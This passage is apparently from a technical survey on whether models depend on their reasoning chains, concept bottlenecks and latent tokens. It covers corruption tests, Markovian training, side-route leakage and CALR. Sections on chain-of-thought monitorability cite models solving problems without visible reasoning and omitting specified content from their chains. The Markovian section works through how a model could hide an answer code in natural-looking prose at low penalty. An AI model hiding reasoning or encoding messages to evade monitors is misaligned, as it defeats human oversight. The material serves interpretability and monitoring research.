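The researchers paraphrased only the beginning of each chain and let the model continue. Paraphrasing the whole chain would have shown little, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and a paraphrase would have kept it.

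The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed fewer than 10%. Filler did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing made little difference. The gain in accuracy did not always show how much the answers depended on the reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet AQuA was the only task where the answers depended on it more.

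On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without it.

### Reasoning on easy and hard tasks

Studies of newer models find the same dependence on difficulty. In Jia and Mu's corrupted-step experiments, Gemma ended with a wrong answer far more often on hard tasks than on grade-school math. They had also used different kinds of corruption on the two sets, so for a closer comparison they changed a number in both. This led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Making the error larger or smaller changed these rates by at most 4 percentage points.

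The table gives, for three models, the share of corrupted chains that ended in a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Grade-school math | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's chains, human annotators found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels.

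The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, rarely followed a corrupted step. It often seemed to detect the error and correct it, which requires reading the text. The corrupted-step test can therefore understate how much a model uses its reasoning if the model has learned to check its work.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning short in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer: making the model answer immediately, training a probe on its internal states, and showing the unfinished text to a different language model, the monitor. The monitor could label the text as not yet pointing to an answer.

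On MMLU, the first two methods predicted the answer well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. The models had largely settled on an answer but kept writing as if they hadn't. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the monitor's accuracy rose almost exactly as fast as the probe's. For GPT-OSS, there was still a clear gap between the monitor and the probe, though it was about half as large as on MMLU.

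The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning once it predicted the answer with high confidence. This shortened the reasoning by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the reasoning on the easier MMLU questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but much of it was necessary on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

### Copying the last number

An answer can depend on the written text without depending on the argument in it. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, shows this for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu took math problems that each model had solved correctly, edited the reasoning, and had the model complete only the final answer. The table gives the share of correct answers. The set of problems varies slightly between rows.

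| Reasoning the model received | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Corrupting the steps hardly mattered as long as the correct answer was still in the text. With correct steps and a wrong final number, the models almost always failed. Qwen and Llama did better when the text simply stopped before the answer, so they could sometimes finish the calculation, but they didn't do so when there was a number to copy. (Gemma's scores are low throughout because the test format interfered with how it answers.)

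In another experiment, Liu left the correct reasoning intact and added a new wrong number at the end. Qwen and Llama gave that number as their answer 87% to 95% of the time. When the text presented the number as the answer ("the answer is X"), Qwen copied it in 89% of cases and Llama in 88%, but when it appeared after "Note:", the rates fell to 21% and 34%. Gemma copied the number less often, 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where the test worked properly.

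The habit also appears when nobody edits the text. The three models' answers then matched the last number in their reasoning 96% to 97% of the time overall, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong.

A model that copies the last number may still have needed the earlier steps to work out that number. Liu's experiments leave this open because they supply finished text and test only the final stage. Jia and Mu test it by making the model write the remaining steps itself. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. If a team corrupts a middle step but leaves the stated answer in place, the model may copy the answer and appear to ignore its reasoning. The team can avoid this by having the model regenerate everything after the corrupted step or by cutting the text before the answer first appears.

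Larger models copied the planted number less often. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave it 9.5% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave it between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on which number was planted. Both still did far worse when the correct answer was missing from the text. These are only two models, and Liu treats the results as preliminary.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

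If seeing the question lets a model bypass its written reasoning, one remedy is to hide the question when the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues train a model this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024, since revised). The model reads the question, x, and writes a chain of reasoning, z, of limited length. The same model then predicts the answer, y, from z without seeing x. This makes the chain a true bottleneck, because the prediction depends only on z, just as the next step in a Markov process depends only on the current state.

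#### The reward and the training method

The reward compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original model:

R = log p(y | z) − log p₀(y | z₀),

where z₀ is the frozen copy's own reasoning about the same question and p₀ is the probability that the copy gives to the correct answer after reading it. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. (The paper uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

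Ordinary gradient descent can't pass through the choice of words, because a model picks one word or another and nothing in between. The researchers therefore use a *policy gradient*, which tries several outputs and makes the better ones more likely. For each question, the model samples a batch of chains. Each chain gets a score, called its *advantage*:

A = (R − average R in the batch) / standard deviation of R in the batch.

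The loss for each chain has three parts:

loss = −A · log p(z | x) − A + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ p₀(z | x)).

The first part treats A as a fixed weight, so training makes chains with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The second part lets A change with the model. Because the reward includes the model's own prediction of the answer, this part trains the model to predict the answer better from the reasoning it reads. The third part penalizes the model for writing differently from the frozen copy, with β set to 0.1.

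The frozen copy's log probability for the correct answer appears in the formula for R, but it cancels when the batch average is subtracted, because all the chains in a batch share it. Suppose three chains give the correct answer log probabilities of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and the frozen copy gives it −2.0. The rewards are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and subtracting their average leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Any other value in place of −2.0 would give the same result. Including this baseline lets readers interpret the reward as an improvement over the original model, but of the three parts of the loss, the frozen copy affects only the penalty.

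#### Accuracy without the question

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The version in the last column was trained the same way, except that it could also see the question when it answered.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reasoning alone | Question also visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
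| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short math problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but almost all of the drop came from GSM8K and MMLU. The differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and the sums are small enough to be chance. On GSM8K the gap was 6.2 points, but a variant that left out the second part of the loss reached 62.2% with the question hidden, so most of that gap may come from the training recipe. On MMLU the gap was 13.2 points, and the best Llama variant without the question still scored 5.9 points lower than the version that could see it.

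The rise from the untrained model's 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K comes partly from learning to fit a usable solution into a small space. The chains could have at most 100 tokens, and in a sample addition problem the untrained model filled its chain with general advice about adding numbers and never reached a sum. Liu measured 89.6% for the same model on 200 GSM8K problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

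#### Corrupting the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. They measured how much more accuracy the reasoning-only model lost than the model that could see the question. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia article, they compared drops in the log probability of the correct text instead. The reasoning-only model's extra drop grew from 0.24 nats when 20% of the reasoning was damaged to 0.98 nats when all of it was.

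The reasoning-only model should be expected to lose more, because it can't see the question. The comparison is more informative about the model that also sees the question, which could evidently answer many ARC-Challenge questions without intact reasoning. On the sums of 15 numbers, seeing the question didn't protect it, and it lost 1.5 points *more* than the reasoning-only model. A model that can't add 15 numbers internally needs its written steps even when it can see the question. Replacing just 20% of the characters in those steps eliminated about half of both models' correct answers.

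#### Could the chains contain a hidden code?

Hiding the question forces the model to get its answer from z, but the answer need not depend on what the words in z mean. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then encode it in its choice of words for z. Viteri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for three reasons.

They argue first that a hard problem leaves the model nothing to encode, because it can't solve the problem before it starts writing. This is convincing for sums of 15 numbers, but less so for multiple-choice science questions. The 175-billion-parameter model of Lanham and colleagues, though much larger, answered 88% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without any reasoning.

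Their second reason is the penalty for unusual writing. It favors ordinary prose, but the model can hide a short code in such prose and incur only a small penalty. Suppose four opening sentences are equally natural and the model uses each to signal one of four options. Always choosing the sentence that signals the correct option adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the divergence from the frozen copy, which β reduces to a penalty of 0.14. The log probability of the correct answer could rise by as much as 1.39. Training rescales the rewards, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but the penalty alone doesn't rule out such a code.

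The third reason is that the chains help other models. As training went on, Llama's reasoning about GSM8K problems made the correct answer more likely for Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could hardly decode a sophisticated code. This is good evidence that the chains contain useful information in plain language. But a chain that states the answer would also help GPT-2. In the paper's sample GSM8K problem, the trained model's reasoning ends with the answer, that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest. GPT-2 could copy that number, as Liu's small models do, without following the calculation.

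The transfer result also can't rule out a code alongside the plain text. A paraphrase test would address this more directly, but Viteri and colleagues did not report one. Cutting the chains just before the stated answer would show how much the steps contribute to the transfer. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, and they allow that the model might compute the answer first and write a justification afterwards.

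### Reading the reasoning as evidence

A chain of reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. A team can check this by comparing accuracy with and without reasoning on the kind of task it cares about. If the two are equal, a flawless chain is weak evidence that the model used sound reasoning, and an error in the chain may not have affected the answer. If accuracy drops sharply without the reasoning, the text must be contributing to the answers, and corrupting or cutting it can help show what it contributes.

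The check has to be repeated for each new model, because models are getting better at working without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, models had to solve math problems without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it had managed problems of up to about 6 minutes.

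OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some architecture changes, and predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. Models may soon be able to do tasks without written reasoning that once required it.

One reply is that reasoning can be informative even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A person who already knows the answer to a sum can still explain correctly how to get it. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer may still be faithful. Jia and Mu likewise accept that a model may ignore a corrupted step and still have written an accurate account of its internal computation. Their test measures only the text's effect on the answer, so it doesn't show whether the computation shaped the text.

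Boppana and colleagues offer some evidence for the reply. The model backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost exclusively in chains where the probe also found a large shift in its expected answer, so a reader could learn something about the model's uncertainty from these remarks. The link held for whole responses, but the results were inconsistent on whether a remark and a shift occurred at the same point.

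The reply matters most to people who read reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it will miss some misbehavior and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile. A written plan to cheat on a test is a reason to investigate, even if the model could have cheated without writing anything. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model won't cheat, especially on tasks it can do without writing. In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

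## Judging concept bottlenecks and their side routes

A concept bottleneck model also gives people an intermediate step to read, but as scores for named concepts instead of prose. For a photograph of a bird, it might score "curved beak" at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *label predictor* then predicts the species from these scores, and people can correct any that are wrong. The scores are a derived channel because the model computes them from the photograph.

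Training requires examples marked with the concepts present, and the loss has one term for the label and one for the concepts. *Joint* training minimizes both terms together, so the label loss can change the concept scores. In *sequential* training, the network learns the concepts first, and the label predictor then learns from the network's concept scores. In *independent* training, the label predictor learns from the marked concepts instead.

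### Why designers add a side route

The named concepts often don't contain enough information to determine the label. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used small pictures of clothing with eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the concepts don't distinguish them. A classifier given the true concepts was 60% accurate, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network. Their model scored 57.1% using concepts alone and 92.4% with a *side route*, which carries extra, unnamed values directly from the input to the label predictor.

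Concept embedding models build the side route into the concept representations. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", blends them according to the concept's score, and passes the blend to the label predictor. The vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information that isn't in the score.

Without a side route, a model can have low accuracy because it predicts concepts wrongly, as well as because concepts are missing. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the concepts in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, from 112 to 22. Two models without a side route scored 47.9% and 49.0%, but a linear classifier given the true values of the same 22 concepts scored 84.9%, so mistakes in predicting the concepts must explain much of the loss. On a set of animal photographs with 9 of 85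 concepts, even the true values gave only 76.2% accuracy. A model with a side route reached 91.8%, so it must have used information that the concepts lacked.

A side route can also make up for a weak label predictor. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, the concepts determine the answer, but a linear label predictor can't express the rule. As *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* points out, the side route can supply the combinations of concepts that the predictor needs. A team that finds heavy use of a side route should therefore try a more flexible label predictor before collecting more concepts.

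### Information hidden in the scores

Concept scores can carry unintended information even in a model without a side route. Suppose two equally common species both have striped wings. Knowing that the wing is striped doesn't help to tell them apart, so a label predictor that knows only this is right half the time. But the network might give "striped wing" a score of 0.91 for species A and 0.97 for species B. Both scores count as "present", so the concept accuracy is perfect. The label predictor can still compute

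100 × (score − 0.94),

which is −3 for A and +3 for B, and so give the correct species a probability of 95%. This lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.05 nats, while the imperfect scores add only about 0.06 nats to the concept loss. Joint training can therefore reward this kind of leakage.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If someone correctly sets "striped wing" to 1 for a bird of species A, the formula gives +6, and the model becomes almost certain that the bird is species B.

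The clothing experiment shows this on a larger scale. A plain concept model without a side route reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 60% for a classifier given the true concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues use this excess as a measure of leakage. As they replaced the model's concept scores with the true concepts, its accuracy fell to about 60%. When they let each label depend only on its relevant concepts, accuracy fell to about 57% and the excess disappeared.

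This measure can't detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the label. In the standard version of CUB, all images of a species share the same concept labels. A classifier given those labels is 100% accurate, so no model can exceed it, even if the model's scores leak.

### Measuring reliance on the side route

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its side route by replacing what the route carries. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of examples whose predicted label stays the same when the side route carries the same value for every input. That value can be an average over the training data or one that the model learns. At 100%, the side route never changes the predicted label.

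Two models with the same score can differ in how much they use their concepts. If a model predicts "yes" for 80% of examples both with and without its side route, the two sets of predictions would agree 68% of the time even if they were unrelated. Replacing the side route's output with an unnatural value, such as an average, can also lower the score by itself, as in other ablations.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* reports low independence scores for models trained only for accuracy, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves. The paper then adds a training penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side route. With the penalty, models with flexible label predictors added the digits accurately without relying on the side route, while models with linear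 label predictors had to give up either accuracy or independence. On photographs of celebrities, the best linear model lost little accuracy, scoring 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

Such a penalty could push information out of the side route and into the concept scores. To prevent this, the experiments rounded each concept to 0 or 1 and did not let the label loss change the concept predictions.

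#### Dropping the side route at random

A simpler method is to remove the whole side route at random during training, with probability p. When the route is removed, the label predictor can lower its loss only by using the concepts. This preserves the training signal for using them, which a quickly learned side route could otherwise remove.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measured how much a model relies on its concepts with *Concept Channel Importance*, the concepts' share of the total reduction in loss. Suppose the concepts alone would reduce the loss by 0.6, the side route alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.0. The concepts contribute 0.6 if added first and 0.2 if added second, which averages to 0.4. Dividing this by the total reduction of 1.0 gives an importance of 0.4. The researchers recommend a value above 0.5, but the side route can still change many predictions at such values.

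Dropping the side route more often raised this value and made corrections more effective. Models with complete concepts needed less dropping and lost a little accuracy as p increased. With incomplete concepts, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network even when p was near 1.

Randomly dropping the side route trains a model to work without it but doesn't penalize the model for using it when it is available. This may be why, in the comparison on celebrity photographs, random dropping improved independence only as far as accuracy allowed, and less than the direct penalty did.

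### Auditing bird classifiers

Another approach is to ask how well the concept scores alone can predict the label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a linear probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores, and defined

bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − the probe's accuracy.

The experiments tested a concept embedding model and a plain concept bottleneck model. Each was trained either on class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species, or on per-image labels, which record what one annotator saw in that image.

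| Model | Concept labels | Own accuracy | Probe accuracy | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.91% | 69.68% | +7.23 |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.52% | 52.21% | +15.31 |
| Plain | Class-level | 72.64% | 69.03% | +3.61 |
| Plain | Per-image | 58.20% | 57.16% | +1.04 |

The plain model's design has no side route, so its gap probably comes more from the method than from a bypass. The researchers note that the model learned its label predictor together with the concepts, while they fitted the probe afterwards. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass, and the 15-point gap is the clearest sign that the concept embedding model uses information beyond its scores.

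#### How the probe affects the gap

A more powerful probe might extract more information from the same scores, which would raise its accuracy and shrink the gap. A weak probe can therefore make a model look as if it bypasses its concepts when the probe just fails to extract the information in them. The audit used only linear probes, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

As a check, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear probe on the concept embedding model's internal vectors. Its accuracy was 68.6% with per-image labels and 75.0% with class-level labels, close to the model's own. So a linear probe was good enough for the vectors, but the concept scores could still hold information that it can't extract. Fitting several probes of increasing strength to the concept scores would test this.

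A gap of zero doesn't rule out a bypass either. If both the scores and the vectors reveal the species, the probe will do well on the scores even if the label predictor uses only the vectors. Replacing the vectors, as the SIS does, would show whether the predictions depend on them.

#### What the concept scores respond to

High concept accuracy can also be misleading. The class-level and per-image labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, partly because a bird's pose can hide its legs or tail. Yet both models matched the class-level labels about 95% of the time, so they must have predicted concepts that are typical of the species but that the annotator had not marked in the image. A model can do this by recognizing the species and inferring its usual features, which reverses the intended order of predicting the concepts first and then using them to identify the species.

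A classifier given the per-image labels themselves identified the species only 37.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues treat this as a rough reference rather than a limit, because the labels are noisy and an image can show finer detail than a label of "present" or "absent".

They then trained networks that computed each concept score from a single small patch of the image. The probe identified the species from these scores 43% of the time, compared with 72% with scores from a network that saw the whole bird. This suggests that much of the species information had come from outside the patch, although the two networks also differed in other ways. Adding the label loss to the small-patch network raised probe accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

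Rounding the scores did not solve the problem. For the plain model trained on class-level labels, the probe reached 69.0% with exact scores and 68.5% with rounded ones. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no values can identify a species even without the small score differences in the striped-wing example.

In another test, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, barely more than blurring a random area did. But blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the scores would have had little indication of why the prediction changed.

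### Restricting what each concept can carry

Almudévar and colleagues penalize the extra information directly in what they call *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each concept has an internal value, z, and the model must make that value predictable from the concept alone. For yes-or-no concepts, the added penalty is

γ · (z − target)²,

where the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. In the striped-wing example, the penalty would pull the values for both species toward +3. The model also adds random noise to z, which blurs small differences that remain.

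To measure leakage, the researchers left some attributes out of the concept set and calculated how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about those attributes once the true concepts were known. The table compares a plain concept model with one trained using the strongest version of the penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects in controlled settings, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

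| Dataset | Leakage, plain | Leakage, penalized | Label accuracy, plain | Label accuracy, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage on the simple images but little of it on the photographs. On CUB, the reduction was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB, so the penalty did not reduce leakage by making the concept predictions much worse.

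The large losses on the simple images show how little the chosen concepts revealed about the label. A weaker penalty on Shapes3D reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell to about 30% only when leakage was almost zero. Even a small leak can be enough to determine the label, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the predicted label depends on the concepts.

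### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage makes concept models impractical, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. Leakage can be *benign* if it supplies information that the concepts lack and stays separate from the values people correct, so that corrections don't erase that information.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss during training, computed with the true concepts in place of all the predicted ones. The model then has to learn to combine correct concepts with whatever its side route supplies. On CUB with 22 concepts, a model trained this way with 500 unnamed side values scored 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. It predicted the concepts almost as well as that model, and correcting them raised its accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that without this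 training, some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections.

He also objects that critics often call leaky models less interpretable without saying how they would measure interpretability. By one measure, his model looks much like the model without leakage. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor, and on average 4.3 of them were the same. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of many small weights, so the 500 side values could together have a large influence even if none ranks among the top five.

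Another of his experiments shows a limit of correction tests. He trained an ordinary network to predict labels without any concept loss, but during training he sometimes replaced 22 of its internal values with true concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, even though nothing directly required its own values to represent the concepts. So a model can learn to use concepts that people supply without relying much on the ones it predicts itself.

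The defence is therefore strongest for systems in which people will correct the concepts. For explanation, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial account is still useful, and that a model without leakage also gives an incomplete account if important concepts are missing. This is reasonable, but readers need to know how partial the account is. A team could give them some idea by reporting the SIS alongside the concepts.

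### Corrections that reach the side route

In most models with a side route, correcting a concept leaves the side values unchanged, so they may go on supporting the old prediction. Marcou and colleagues let the correction spread. Their model predicts the concept scores and side values together, along with estimates of how they vary with one another. For one concept and one side value, the update is

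change in side value = (covariance / variance of the concept score) × change in the concept score.

The model applies this to scores before converting them to probabilities. If a correction raises a concept score from −1 to 2 and the ratio is 0.6, the side value rises by 1.8. If the concept score and side value don't vary together, the side value doesn't change.

With 22 bird concepts and 20 side values, the model scored 68.2% before any corrections, well above the scores of the two models without a side route. With all the concepts corrected, it scored over 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts.

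Spreading the corrections was not enough when the side route had 500 values. Correcting concepts then barely changed accuracy unless training also included a label loss on corrected concepts, like Espinosa Zarlenga's. With that loss, the model responded strongly to corrections whether the side route had 20 values or 500.

### Concepts inside a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before the model predicts a word, it splits its hidden state into three parts:

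hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. The unknown concepts are a much larger set that the model learns without human labels, and the residual is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

This sum is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. It would be exact even if the known concepts contributed nothing, so a team has to check how much each part contributes. The researchers apply dropout to the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it. They report that larger models route more of their predictions through concepts and less through the residual. But both the residual and the unknown concepts can act as side routes around the known concepts, so only the known concepts' share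 matters to a reader.

Concept bottlenecks appear to reduce capability only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments at several scales, the concept parts reduced capability by a small amount that stayed the same as the model grew.

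## Making the channel necessary and testing again

A team that finds a bypass needs to know its cause before choosing a repair, because a repair that fixes one cause may not fix another. For example, hiding the question won't help a model that can't produce useful latent tokens.

### Choosing a repair

The table lists four causes. More than one can be present at once.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Repair |
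|---|---|---|
| Redundant data | The other inputs predict the channel's content | Add examples where similar inputs need different answers |
| An open direct route | Neither another example's content nor oracle content changes accuracy much | Hide the other inputs from the answering part |
| A costly channel | The loss includes a charge for information in the channel | Reduce the charge or make part of it unavoidable |
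| A channel the model can't fill | Oracle content gives much higher accuracy than the model's own | Improve the training of the part that produces the content |

Redundant data are mainly a problem for external channels. If the scene always reveals the task, a robot needs demonstrations that pair familiar scenes with new instructions, and repairs that leave the data unchanged can do little to help.

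The usual problem with derived channels is that a direct route stays open. Markovian training closes it completely by always hiding the question from the part of the model that answers. Masked training hides only the relevant part of an image, and side-route dropout closes the route at random. A model trained with the route closed some of the time learns to work from the channel alone, but may still rely on the direct route when it is open. Closing the route completely makes the channel a bottleneck, so the model loses any information the channel can't carry.

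Variational autoencoders typically penalize using the channel. Free bits or a guaranteed minimum divergence can remove the incentive to leave the code empty.

LanteRn had the fourth problem on the rotation puzzles, which it solved far more often with oracle tokens than with its own. In that case, the part of the model that produces the content needs a better training signal. Closing the direct route without improving that signal would only force the model to rely on poor content.

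A team can also remove the channel. This is the easiest option if the team wanted the channel only for accuracy and the model is just as accurate without it.

### Repairing latent reasoning with CALR

Wei and colleagues published CALR in October 2026 to fix the faults they had found in RoT and DLR-SFT. RoT's vectors contained almost no information about the problem, and DLR-SFT answered from the question instead of its codes. CALR trains its latent tokens through a separate reader that has no access to the question.

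1. **Create reference latents.** A frozen vision encoder turns a picture of a written solution into 256 vectors, and a small network condenses these into 32. This network learns to keep enough detail for a frozen text-recognition model to recover the solution. It covers dense parts of the page in smaller segments, which raised the similarity between the recovered and original text from 95.3% to 99.1%.
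2. **Train the reader and freeze it.** The reader is a copy of the base model with a few added weights. It receives the reference latents without the question and learns to produce both the answer and the written solution.
3. **Train the producer.** This part reads the question and generates 32 latents of its own, which the frozen reader must be able to use.
4. **Refine the latents in blocks.** The producer now generates four blocks of eight latents, each of which can draw on the blocks before it. For every block after the first, training hides the question from the producer half the time, so information about the problem has to come from the earlier blocks.

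With y as the answer, c as the written solution and z as the generated latents, the producer's loss is

loss = −log p(y | z) − η · log p(c | z) − λ · log p_text(c | z).

The first two terms come from the frozen reader and the third from the text-recognition model. The weights η and λ set how much the solution counts compared with the answer.

The question appears in none of these terms, so no direct route can fit the answers and weaken the training signal. If the reader ignored z, it would give the same answer to every question, and the loss would stay high. Freezing the reader also prevents it from adapting to whatever the producer generates.

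The last two terms form the *derivation loss*. With the answer term alone, the producer could compute the answer and store only that in the latents. The derivation loss stays high unless the latents also contain the steps. A low derivation loss doesn't ensure that the answer depends on those steps, because a reader could still copy the final number. The experiment that swapped one intermediate result is better evidence of dependence, since CALR usually gave the answer that followed from the new number.

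The most accurate version of CALR uses the same model to generate the latents and to answer, and the model can see the question when it answers. Training hides the question from the answering part every time in the first pass through the data, half the time in the second and 30% of the time after that. The frozen reader still supervises the latents. In use, this version can answer directly from the question, so only testing can show whether it relies on its latents.

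#### Accuracy and the two RoT baselines

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K-Aug for versions of the same base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, along with the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.2% | 0 |
| RoT | 37.8% | 32 |
| DLR-SFT | 48.0% | 6.3 |
| DLR with reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 6.5 |
| CALR | 63.8% | 32 |
| Written reasoning | 81.2% | 127.3 |

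CALR beat RoT by 26 points with the same number of latents. DLR with reinforcement learning came within half a point of CALR and used far fewer tokens. But Wei and colleagues tested only DLR-SFT for reliance on the codes, so it isn't clear whether the reinforcement-learning version uses them.

RoT scored 37.8% in the main comparison, which used all 1,319 test problems, and 43% in the ablation experiments, which used a fixed random sample of 300. In another experiment on the full set, it scored 38.2%. A random sample of 300 would miss the full-set score by 5 points or more roughly one time in 20, so chance is a plausible explanation for the difference.

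The sample doesn't seem to have been much easier in general, since CALR scored 64.3% on it and 63.8% on the full set. CALR's lead over RoT was 21.3 points on the sample and 26 on the full set. The full set gives the better estimate of that lead, but the sample is suitable for comparing each model with its own ablated versions.

#### Testing whether CALR uses its latents

The swap described earlier showed that CALR can hardly answer with another problem's latents, and other replacements are just as damaging. With the question still visible, its accuracy was 1.1% when every problem got the same latents, 1.7% when noise replaced them, and 0.8% with no latents.

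These drops show that CALR relies strongly on the latents, but they overstate how much the latents improve accuracy. The same base model scored 26.2% when trained to answer directly, so CALR seems to have lost the ability to answer directly. Its 37.6-point gain over the directly trained model better measures what the whole method adds.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts. With no frozen reader and the question fully visible to the answering part, accuracy after the third step was 39.7%. Adding the frozen reader raised it to 46.8%, and hiding the question raised it to 52.2%. Refinement brought the full system to 63.8%, but only to 56.3% without the frozen reader during that step. The researchers report only accuracy for these versions, so it isn't clear which parts produce the reliance.

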